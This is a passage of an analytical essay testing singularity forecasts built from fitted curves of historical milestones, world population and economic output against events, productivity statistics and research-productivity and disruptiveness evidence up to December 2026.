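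For milestones to speed up this much, every necessary step would have to speed up too. Suppose that 90 per cent of a 45-year interval is thinking and writing software, and the other 10 per cent is building factories, running medical trials and changing laws. If the first part took no time, the interval would still be four and a half years. For the interval to fall to six days, the slow part could take no more than about 1/2,700 of the original 45 years. Machines might shorten the slow part by building factories faster or replacing some trials with simulations, but it would have to shrink almost to nothing, including the time people need to accept a change.

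Even software does not yet change every few days. Ge and colleagues use a list of frontier AI models that has five releases from 2025, spaced 29 to 104 days apart. Few people would count each release as an event on the scale of farming, although together they might qualify as one.

### Whether people will slow it down

Modis's last argument is that society restrains trends that threaten to run away, often without anyone intending it. Deaths from car accidents in the United States rose steeply until the mid-1920s, then stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for about six decades. An S-curve he fitted to AIDS deaths up to 1988 levelled off at 2.3 per cent of all American deaths, and later data up to the mid-1990s followed it closely. He also counts the slowing of world population growth as an example of this unplanned restraint.

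The AIDS forecast was a success, but these examples give only limited support to the idea of a brake on technology. The death rate from cars stayed level while the number of cars kept growing, so society limited the harm and not the technology. Nuclear energy is a closer parallel. Its share of the world's energy at first grew faster than the shares of coal, oil and gas had, and then opposition slowed it. Modis thinks that deeper forces were at work and that the environmentalists behaved "more like puppets". This version of the theory is hard to test, because any trend that slows can count as regulated, and any that continues can count as one society has not yet found dangerous.

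The 2026 debate about AI is a clearer test, because the people who want a slowdown have said so publicly. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart of time horizons helped build support for one, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea became front-page news in the United States that summer. Publishing an extrapolation can therefore help make it false. Sandberg and colleagues make the same point about epidemics, where a gloomy forecast succeeds if it leads people to act and the disease then spreads less than predicted.

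On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. His proposals for a law, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

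The waiting period matters most for the pace of milestones. Even if all the other work took no time, a developer could complete only four to six rounds of improvement a year. If each milestone depended on a new and much stronger model, milestones six days apart would need 61 rounds a year, so a fairly mild rule could prevent the extrapolated pace. The rule would slow milestones less if a single model could make many great discoveries between rounds.

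Whether anyone will apply such a brake is much less certain. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call in September. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article of December 2026, reports the dispute. Amodei himself opposes a general pause. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer on 4 December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law.

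In the AI case, people have so far noticed a steep trend and argued about slowing it, which falls short of the reliable self-control Modis describes. A law in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue, unless other governments joined the kind of international effort the July letter requested.

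## What population and economic output did on the same curve

For most of the past two thousand years, world population seemed to follow the same formula that Korotayev later fitted to the milestones, with almost the same singularity date. The population date passed in November 2026.

### A singularity on Friday the 13th

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They fitted this curve, where N is the number of people and t the year:

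N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. The date 2026.87 corresponds to Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the choice of day a joke and notes that von Foerster's paper gives an error of five and a half years either way.

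Korotayev uses a rounded version, N = 215,000/(2027 − t), with N in millions. It accounts for 99.6 per cent of the variation in population estimates from 1000 to 1970. Here are both versions against the real figures, in billions:

| Year | 1960 formula | Rounded formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 7.9 |
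| 13 November 2026 | infinite | over 1,600 | 8.3 |

Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which restates United Nations projections, gives a growth rate of 0.83 per cent for 2026. The 1960 formula doesn't match today's population even within its error margin. If the singularity were five and a half years late, the formula would still put more than 30 billion people on Earth today.

Observers disagree about when the formula failed. Umpleby's list of follow-up articles includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population ahead of the curve as late as 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter in about 1993. Korotayev puts the break in the early 1970s.

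The growth rate explains most of the disagreement. On the rounded hyperbola, annual growth is one divided by the years left, so it should have been 1.6 per cent in 1963, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked in 1963 at just over 2 per cent and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). Growth dropped below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s, but the total was then more than 10 per cent above the original 1960 curve, which took about two decades to catch up. Checking only the total in 1990 would therefore have missed a slowdown that had already lasted a quarter of a century.

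The population curve had also given a stable singularity date, while the milestone curve's date is only roughly stable. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted their date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could predict it to within about ten years, since they had to extend a record of nearly two thousand years by only 4 per cent.

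That 4 per cent is misleading because, although the extension was short in calendar time, population on the curve rises from under 3 billion to infinity in those 68 years, so nearly all the growth lies in the part that nobody had observed. The formula also does badly for the distant past, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago.

### People, ideas and food

On a logistic curve, crowding slows a population's growth. The 1960 paper reverses this for human beings, on the grounds that people communicate and can form coalitions against nature. If growth per person rises in proportion to the number of people, then

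dN/dt = N²/C

and the solution is the hyperbola N = C/(t* − t).

The paper says little about what the coalitions do. Scott Alexander's essay *1960* (2019) credits von Foerster with the idea that larger populations make more discoveries, but that argument is not in the 1960 paper. The economist Michael Kremer worked it out in "Population Growth and Technological Change", published in 1993. It goes round in a loop:

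1. Every person has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everyone else can copy it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast.
2. Better technology gets more food and goods from the same land.
3. Families use the extra output to raise more surviving children, until income per person is back at subsistence.
4. The larger population has more ideas, and the loop starts again.

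In symbols, let A be the level of technology and L the population. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × L^α, where α is less than 1 because extra workers on the same fields add less and less. Step 3 keeps output per person, A × L^(α − 1), at the subsistence level, which means that L grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A, in percentage terms. Step 1 makes the growth rate of A equal to gL, where g is a constant. Putting the two together:

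growth rate of L = [g/(1 − α)] × L

This is again the equation for the hyperbola. With Korotayev's constant, a world population of 215 million grows by 0.1 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in about seven centuries, while a population of 2,150 million grows by 1 per cent a year, which doubles it in about seventy years.

Some of Kremer's evidence doesn't depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500 the region with the largest population had the most advanced technology and the one with the smallest had the simplest, as the loop predicts. With so few cases, though, differences in crops, animals and climate could explain much of the ranking.

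The loop might also explain part of the milestone curve. Korotayev reports Alexey Fomin's calculation that the human population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the intervals shrank by a similar factor. If both figures are right, milestones in human history became more frequent roughly in proportion to population.

Bellina and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat the two curves as products of one process. In their model, population grows through pairs of people, while milestones arise from combinations of any size. Korotayev does distinguish the two mathematically, since he compares the *number* of people with the *rate* of milestones. But the explanation can't cover the many milestones on both lists that are older than human beings.

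### How falling births broke the loop

Step 3 stopped working in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when people grew richer but began to have fewer children than they could afford to feed. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, a summary of the United Nations' 2024 projections. Births have probably already fallen below the level that keeps a population steady, according to a newer analysis reported in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026).

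Under the old rule, today's population of 8.3 billion would be growing by 3.9 per cent a year. Actual growth is about a fifth of that, so the relation between population size and growth rate has changed. The world hasn't just moved back to an earlier point on the same hyperbola.

Biological limits would soon have stopped population from following the curve anyway. Alexander assumes that a population could at most double each generation, even in paradise. With 25-year generations, that is 2.8 per cent a year, which the rounded hyperbola passes in 1991. Some countries have grown faster for a while, so the exact limit is debatable, but no plausible number of births could have doubled the world's population in the three and a half years after 2020, as the curve required. The fall in births turned the acceleration into a slowdown well before growth reached the biological limit.

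Cohen says that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation didn't, but the paper's last section did, calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by bringing the average family down to a little above two children. The average is now close to that, mostly because of couples' own decisions. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as tongue-in-cheek and says its larger point was that past data can't predict a system that regulates itself.

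A fit that had held for centuries therefore failed within about fifteen years of publication, because more food no longer led to more people. No one could have predicted this change from the earlier data, which came almost entirely from a world in which it did. The milestone curve fits its data even more closely, but it is no less vulnerable to a change of this kind, and its causes are much less clear.

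The break also allows a rough alternative to extrapolating the milestone curve. If the milestone rate is proportional to population, as Fomin's figures suggest, Korotayev's two formulas give 1.886 milestones a year for every 215 billion people, or one about every 14 years for a world of 8.3 billion. The United Nations expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Milestones would then be 11 years apart, so they would never come weekly. This estimate is no better than Panov's list, which it takes at face value, but it is based on the supposed cause of the acceleration instead of the curve.

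### From population to output

People kept having ideas that raised output, but the extra output no longer led to more people, so it raised incomes instead. Alexander argues that this was the industrial revolution, with total output staying on its old path while growth began to make people richer. Machines could replace workers in the fields, but "tractors can't invent things". He finds that the time the world economy takes to double shrank for most of history and stopped shrinking in about 1960.

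The slowdown in births didn't immediately reduce the supply of ideas, because a growing share of people became researchers. But Alexander notes that the easiest discoveries tend to come first. According to MIT's summary of *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, the past seventy years also show that growth depends on choices about technology and policy as well as on demography. So the end of rapid population growth is a good explanation for the end of the acceleration, but not the only possible one.

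Economists have read the long record of output in two main ways. In "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fits it with three periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. His estimates imply the speed-ups in the third column:

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
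| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| A possible next mode | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

The last row assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large as the other two. Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days instead of years.

Two speed-ups are little evidence for a forecast, and the result is sensitive to the doubling time used for industry. Hanson's model uses 6.3 years, faster than the world economy has ever doubled, because it treats the present as a mixture in which farming still holds industry back. If we use 15 years, which is closer to the doubling time in the fastest postwar decades, the industrial speed-up drops to 61 times and the next doubling time becomes three weeks to three months.

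Hanson's curve never becomes infinite within a mode, because each mode is exponential, but repeating the pattern without end would still produce a singularity. In his data, each mode multiplies output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings. At two weeks per doubling, the next mode would last four months. The mode after that, if 150 times faster, would last less than a day, and infinitely many more would fit into the following few minutes. The durations shrink by a constant factor, as the intervals between milestones do on Modis's fitted curve.

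David Roodman's "Modeling the Human Trajectory" (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead treats the whole record since 10,000 BCE as one accelerating process with random shocks. Leaving out the shocks, its equation has the form

dY/dt = sY^(1 + B) + δY

where Y is world output and s, B and δ are constants estimated from the data. If s and B are both positive, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman's fit makes this nearly certain, with a median date of 2047. The shocks are a real improvement on Korotayev's method, since they let the model give a range of dates and show which past periods it would have found surprising.

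Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, which would contradict the laws of physics. When he adds natural resources that the economy can use up, the explosion turns into a collapse. He concludes that the human system is unstable, not that growth is bound to rise. His simulations start from the present economy, so they can only put the explosion in the future. If growth stays ordinary for another twenty years, a new fit will give a later date, much as Kelly complained that the singularity is always near.

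### How good the early figures are

Both readings depend on estimates of output for periods when nobody kept accounts, and economists usually derive those from population estimates. Ben Garfinkel examined these estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

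An error in one population estimate can reverse the trend. The historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, one of Korotayev's sources, puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. On those figures, the average doubling time falls from about 1,850 years in the first period to 1,140 years in the second, so growth speeds up. If the true figure for 1 CE was 255 million, one and a half times as high, the doubling time rises from about 1,670 years to 2,040, so growth slows down.

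The reasoning may also be circular. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who replied to Garfinkel, accepts that much of the historical data is made up, often by authors with their own models of how populations grow. If a historian fills a gap by assuming smooth growth, a curve fitted to the result partly reflects that assumption. The estimates that von Foerster used may have the same fault, so a typical error of 7 per cent is weaker evidence about the ancient world than it seems.

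Garfinkel suggests another explanation that fits at least as well. Growth may have been slow and roughly steady for thousands of years, then jumped to a much higher level in the centuries around the industrial revolution. On this view, the industrial revolution had its own causes and wasn't part of a curve that was already rising. A hyperbola that runs through all of history gives some reason to expect further acceleration, whereas a single jump gives none, though it doesn't rule out another jump.

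Christiano agrees that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are probably too poor to use, but he thinks that dropping them removes evidence from both sides. They supported an acceleration before 1500, but they also showed slower growth than a hyperbola would predict. The best data begin after 1500 and show growth speeding up over several centuries, which a single exponential for the industrial age fits badly. He also objects that separate growth modes have more adjustable numbers than one curve, so they ought to fit better even if they are wrong. But he counts the slow growth of recent decades, which hyperbolas fit poorly, as one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration.

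Garfinkel's argument is stronger on the ancient figures, and Christiano's is stronger on the centuries from 1500 to 1950. That leaves evidence of about 450 years of acceleration followed by several decades without it, far less than the twelve thousand years of evidence that the long charts appear to offer.

### AI in place of births

Alexander says the singularity was cancelled because people lost their reliable way of turning money into researchers. The old way was to grow more food and raise more children. AI could provide a new way, if a richer economy can buy more computers and each computer can do the work of a researcher. Economic growth would again add researchers, whose ideas would produce more growth, without the twenty-year wait for a child to grow up.

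AI that only helps researchers is not enough to close this loop. Alexander told a reader of his essay that if one AI doubles a scientist's output, giving the same scientist a second AI will not triple it. Because scientists remain scarce, research can grow in proportion to spending only if machines can do all of the work or the remaining human part somehow stops mattering.

Whether the loop then accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. A standard way to write this is

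growth rate of A = c × R × A^(−β)

where A is again the level of technology, R is the number of researchers, c is a constant and β measures the rising difficulty. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises. Now suppose that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to output, and output in proportion to A. Then R is proportional to A, and

growth rate of A = c′ × A^(1 − β)

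with c′ as a new constant. If β is below 1, growth keeps accelerating and A becomes infinite at a finite date. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 it slows down. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 for the American economy as a whole but only 0.2 for computer chips. By this simple rule, AI researchers would cause an explosion in chip design but not in the economy.

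The rule changes if machines also replace workers in factories, mines and building sites. The economy could then use its output to build machines that build more machines, and the number of AI researchers would multiply even while new ideas were scarce. In the simplest models of this kind, growth accelerates without limit for any value of β. So the outcome depends less on how clever the machines are than on whether any necessary work still requires people.

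Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make the strongest economic case for a slow response in "Past Automation and Future A.I." (2026). In their model, machines gradually take over more tasks in both production and research, but some tasks, which they call "weak links", hold back the rest. Growth accelerates, yet output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. They base these numbers on how automation has gone so far, so the estimate would be too low if AI took over the remaining tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

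Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2025) estimates an even smaller effect, a rise in productivity of at most about 0.7 per cent over ten years. But the estimate covers what AI adds by doing existing tasks more cheaply and leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research in general. The loop depends on that possibility, so the estimate is not much of an objection to it.

The loop might start inside AI research, where the product is software and new versions don't need new factories. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimate that if AI fully automated this work, there would be a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in one year, and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. But researchers also need computers to run experiments, and a shortage of them may limit progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl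 Wu (2025) used records from four AI companies to estimate whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power. The answer was yes in one version of their model and no in the other.

Christiano describes how a new loop could look sudden in the statistics even if nothing changed abruptly. If an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, hardly anyone notices its effect on growth while it is 1 per cent of the total. When it reaches 10 per cent, it adds about 5 percentage points a year to the growth of the whole economy, and a year or two later it adds about 10. He suspects the older revolutions happened the same way, when a small, fast-growing part of the world became a large one.

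### Doubling output is not a milestone

Even output that doubled in weeks would not imply a milestone every few days, because an economy can double its output by making more of what it already makes. Between 1980 and 2010 the Chinese economy doubled about every seven years, largely by building the kinds of factories, railways and power stations that already existed elsewhere. Those doublings changed hundreds of millions of lives, but none of them appears on Modis's or Panov's list of milestones.

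The number of doublings per milestone also varies with the list of milestones. On Hanson's figures, output doubled about eight times in each growth mode. If a new mode doubled output every two weeks and also lasted eight doublings, the next great transition would come after about four months. Modis's milestones are closer together. World output rose about sixfold, or roughly two and a half doublings, between his milestones of 1950 and 1995. At that ratio, output that doubled every two weeks would bring a new milestone about every five weeks.

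Neither ratio has to hold. Self-copying factories could double output every two weeks for a year and bring only one change that a historian would consider as important as farming, the arrival of the factories themselves. In contrast, the discovery of DNA's structure is part of Modis's 1950 milestone but added almost nothing to output at the time.

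## How the forecasts have turned out

Most of the dates predicted from the milestone curves for the first quarter of this century have passed. To check these forecasts, we need to count the milestones since 1995. Modis's own updated list includes one.

### Modis's two curves

The exponential fit failed by a wide margin. In a January 2020 update, Modis noted that none of the milestones it had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had occurred. His 2022 journal paper on entropy and complexity added 2020 and 2021 to the missing dates. There had been many small milestones, Modis wrote, "but nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". The shortfall is larger than five, because the same fit predicts infinitely many milestones before about 2021. Modis had always presented this curve as one to reject, so its failure counts in his favour.

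Modis's own forecast, the logistic fit, put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078. He suggested that 2033 might bring a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars, and that 2078 might bring teleportation or the creation of life. But in 2025 he counted AI as a milestone comparable in importance to the internet and dated it to 2023, ten years before the fit's next milestone was due.

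Modis then refitted the logistic with AI included, which moved the milestone after AI from 2078 to between 2050 and 2052. The old curve peaked at the internet, so the next milestone should have brought less change. On the new curve, which peaks between the internet and AI, AI brings about 60 per cent more change than the 2033 milestone did on the old one.

In 2002 Modis concluded that "we are sitting on top of the world", and in 2025 he wrote that the arrival of AI seemed to reinforce this. I think it weakens his conclusion, because a peak that is still at the present after more than twenty years looks like the bias towards the present that Sandberg and colleagues found in early S-curve fits.

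The new fit also rests on little data. Modis says the milestones before the Renaissance follow a plain exponential and barely affect the shape of the peak, so the forecast depends mainly on the last six milestones. He considers this an advantage because people are unlikely to have forgotten any of the greatest events since the Renaissance. But six milestones have only five intervals between them, and the curve has three adjustable constants.

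### Whether the intervals are still shrinking

Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, writes that a slowing of the "time compression" has recently become noticeable. His table gives the date of the most prominent event or events in each cluster, while the 2025 paper also gives the average date of the whole cluster. The intervals in years are:

| Interval | Prominent events | Cluster averages |
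|---|---|---|
| Printing press to steam engine | 287 | 311 |
| Steam engine to modern physics | 103 | 127 |
| Modern physics to nuclear energy, DNA and transistor | 46 | 55 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA and transistor to internet | 46 | 44 |
| Internet to AI | 28 | 28 |

The latest interval is the shortest in both columns, so milestones were still arriving faster in 2023, but the acceleration was weaker than before. From the domestication of fire to AI, the intervals on the 2026 list shrank by an average factor of 2.2 at each step. Two average steps would have cut the 46-year interval after 1903 to about nine years, but it fell only to 28. No other two consecutive steps shortened the interval so little.

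This is weak evidence because it depends on the date of one milestone. Modis's AI cluster also includes big data and social media, which had spread widely long before 2023. If we date AI from 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, the last interval shrinks to 17 years and the slowdown mostly disappears.

A fall in the pace is still only a forecast. Modis's fit puts the next milestone 27 to 29 years after AI, about as long as the gap between the internet and AI. The interval after that is longer, at 35 to 40 years. If he is right, the slowdown won't show up in the intervals until the late 2070s.

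### Korotayev's curves in December 2026

A hyperbola with constant C and singularity date t* implies a definite number of milestones between any two dates before t*. Adding up the rate from the start of 2000 to 5 December 2026 gives

C × ln[(t* − 2000)/(t* − 2026.93)]

The first two rows of the table use the curves that Korotayev fitted. The last two keep his constant for Modis's list but take the singularity date from a single recent interval:

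| Source of the singularity date | t* | Milestones since 2000 | Interval now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to Panov's list | 2027 | 11 | 2 weeks |
| Fit to Modis's list | 2029 | 5 | 1 year |
| Interval after 1950 | 2042 | 2 | 7 years |
| Interval after 1995 | 2053 | 1 or 2 | 13 years |

(Stepping from one milestone to the next, as in the earlier calculations, gives eight and four for the first two rows. The sum is higher because it lets the rate rise within each interval.)

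With one milestone on Modis's latest list, both fitted curves have failed at their fitted dates. But those dates were always uncertain by years, and a hyperbola that ends in 2042 or 2053 is compatible with the record so far. However, anyone could move the end date later again in 2040. Panov's date was 2004, plus or minus 15 years, and that range ended in 2019.

Korotayev expected a slowdown. He reads the singularity date as a sign that the trend is about to reverse, and he puts the turning point for population and world output at 1973. In 2001, Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, calculated a singularity date of 1981, and he also described the period after it as a slowdown. Panov turned to the slowdown of science and technology soon after calculating a singularity date of 2004.

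These forecasts of a slowdown have held up better than the curves, partly because they are harder to test. Many different histories would fit a turning point anywhere between 1973 and 2029. Population growth has slowed, as Korotayev says, but the interval that began in 1995 on Modis's list is shorter than the one before it.

### Which forecast came closest

If AI counts as the milestone of 2023, we can compare the forecasts for the first milestone after the internet:

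| Forecast | Date | Error | Milestones due by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's exponential | 2009 | 14 years early | infinitely many |
| Korotayev's curve for Modis's list | 2011 | 12 years early | 4 |
| Schmidhuber's halving series | 2020 | 3 years early | 1 |
| Bellina and colleagues, with corrected dates | 2025 | 2 years late | 1 |
| Modis's logistic | 2033 | 10 years late | 0 |
| No change from 45 years | 2040 | 17 years late | 0 |

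Schmidhuber's series did best among the forecasts made before the event, even though he suspected it reflected his own wishes. Bellina and colleagues published in 2025, after the event, and their date is close only after their starting year is corrected. A single event can't show which method is right. The next dates in Schmidhuber's series, 2030 and 2035, will soon provide a much harder test.

The ranking also depends on the date assigned to AI. With AI in 2023, the error of Modis's logistic is four years smaller than that of his exponential. With AI in 2020, the exponential would be closer, with an error of 11 years against the logistic's 13, although it would still have predicted many later milestones that never happened.

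### Whether the proofs of 2026 are milestones

The count of one also depends on what we call a separate event, and two results from the autumn of 2026 are good test cases. On 26 October, OpenAI published a proof that its AI models had produced of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company's article *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the work. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

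We could treat both proofs as part of the AI milestone, as one new milestone, or as two. The table multiplies the latest interval by Korotayev's constant, as before, to get the singularity date it implies:

| Treatment of the proofs | Milestones since 2000 | Latest interval | Implied singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of AI, 2023 | 1 | 28 years | about 2053 |
| Together, one milestone of 2026 | 2 | 3 years | 2029 |
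| Two separate milestones | 3 | 25 days | 16 December 2026 |

The second choice gives the exact date of Korotayev's curve for Modis's list, and the third gives a date within about two weeks of the curve for Panov's list. It would also make Modis's forecast of 2050 wrong by 24 years. The rows differ only in how two proofs are grouped, so someone who wanted to confirm any of these curves in December 2026 could do so by choosing the grouping.

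Modis's method favours the first choice. He combines events that are close together in time, and the clusters in his latest list are broad enough to put Sputnik with the transistor, and social media with AI. His "major" milestones are those that appear at least twice in his data, so a proof would count as major only if more than one list-maker chose it. The mathematics he names is Euclidean geometry, and zero and decimals, which are whole systems that other people went on to use. His tables don't name the proof of any single theorem. Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, the year of the internet milestone, but it isn't among the events listed for that milestone.

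The equal-importance assumption is another reason to count the Riemann proof as part of AI rather than as a separate event. To count separately, it would have to matter about as much as the steam engine. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and many had proved theorems that assumed it, so the proof confirms those theorems but changes little outside mathematics. Its wider significance is probably what it shows about the abilities of machines.

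The second choice is also defensible. Modis lists the transistor and the internet separately, though the internet runs on transistors. A historian in 2100 might likewise separate the first AI systems that millions of people talked to from the first that made great discoveries. This would be reasonable if machine discovery goes on to transform medicine, energy or materials, but nobody can know that a few weeks after the proofs.

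Modis's own papers suggest that such delays are not rare, though he thinks people recognised the importance of most milestones at once. In 2022 he found no milestone in the previous 25 years, but in 2025 he included social media, which billions of people were already using in 2022, in a milestone he dated to 2023. A forecast of milestones is testable only if the forecaster decides in advance how to count them, for example by naming the encyclopedias that must include an event by 2050 for it to count.

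### Productivity and research effort

Economic statistics avoid this problem because nobody has to choose the events. The broadest measure is labour productivity, or output per hour of work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, it has grown as follows in American businesses outside farming:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
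| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Growth has recovered from a slow decade to about its long-run average. The newest figures are slightly stronger, with productivity in the third quarter of 2026 up 2.4 per cent on a year earlier. In that quarter alone it rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures are erratic, and even the yearly figure has been revised up from the first estimate, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

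Korotayev's 2029 curve implies that the milestone rate quadrupled between the end of 2019 and September 2026. If productivity growth had also quadrupled from its 2010s pace, it would now be about 6 per cent a year. The comparison is loose, because a great invention can take decades to raise output. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economist Paul David showed that American factories did not get large gains from electric motors until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. The figures therefore don't rule out a large effect from AI later, but they do show that American output per hour is not yet growing several times faster than it used to.

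Progress can also stay steady while becoming more expensive. Bloom and colleagues, whose estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find came up earlier, measure this with a simple ratio:

research productivity = growth rate/number of researchers

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, American research effort rose about 23-fold while productivity growth fell by almost half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In an August 2026 article on whether science is slowing down, The Economist treats these findings as separate evidence that it is.

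A 41-fold fall in research productivity over about seven decades is a decline of roughly 5 per cent a year. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 or 14 years to keep growth constant, and more often than that for growth to accelerate. With population growth slowing, the increase would have to come from machines that do research. AI companies have only begun to measure how much such machines contribute.

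Falling research productivity removes one reason to expect milestones to come faster. More researchers now work in the world than at any earlier time, yet on these figures growth has so far been roughly constant or falling. Milestones need not become rarer, though, because the ratio doesn't account for the value of each discovery.

### The dispute over disruptive science

Citations provide a way to test whether discoveries still break with earlier work. The usual measure is the CD index, which looks at the papers published in the years after a given paper, usually five:

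CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 10 and B and R are both 5, the index is (10 − 5)/20, or 0.25. A score near 1 means that later researchers mostly cite the paper but not the earlier work it cites, and a score near −1 means that they mostly cite both.

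In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that average scores had fallen steeply since the mid-twentieth century. Their data covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, according to a University of Minnesota summary. Newspapers and politicians took the result as evidence that science was running out of breakthroughs.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) point out that B and R are zero for a paper with no references, so a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. A fault in the plotting software left about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with this score out of the original charts, but the averages still included them. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents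 did have them. The databases had lost these references, more often for older work. When they excluded records with no listed references, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* by adding the critics' correction to their own statistical model. The average score of papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, almost as much as the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was non-research material, including editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and some of the *Captain Underpants* children's books, none of which would be expected to cite earlier work.

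*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026, and neither conceded. In a statement from Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the critics say that almost the entire decline disappears, but add that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. Their published article has a milder title than the 2024 version, saying only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, says in a statement that more than 100 independent studies have found a decline.

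That number is less decisive than it sounds, because many of the 105 studies use the same index and could share its faults. The inventory that lists them, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), was also written with the original researchers' help. One study in it compares the index for more than six million patents with a measure based on the patents' text. The index falls steadily, while the text measure rises and falls with the economy. Park and colleagues also cite studies that find a decline without using citation data, and others that find rising disruptiveness in young fields such as AI.

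Other critics object to the index itself. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that it falls automatically as the literature grows. Longer reference lists make a later paper more likely to cite at least one of the same sources, which raises B and R. The Economist reports that, after correcting for this, they found disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the measure altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*.

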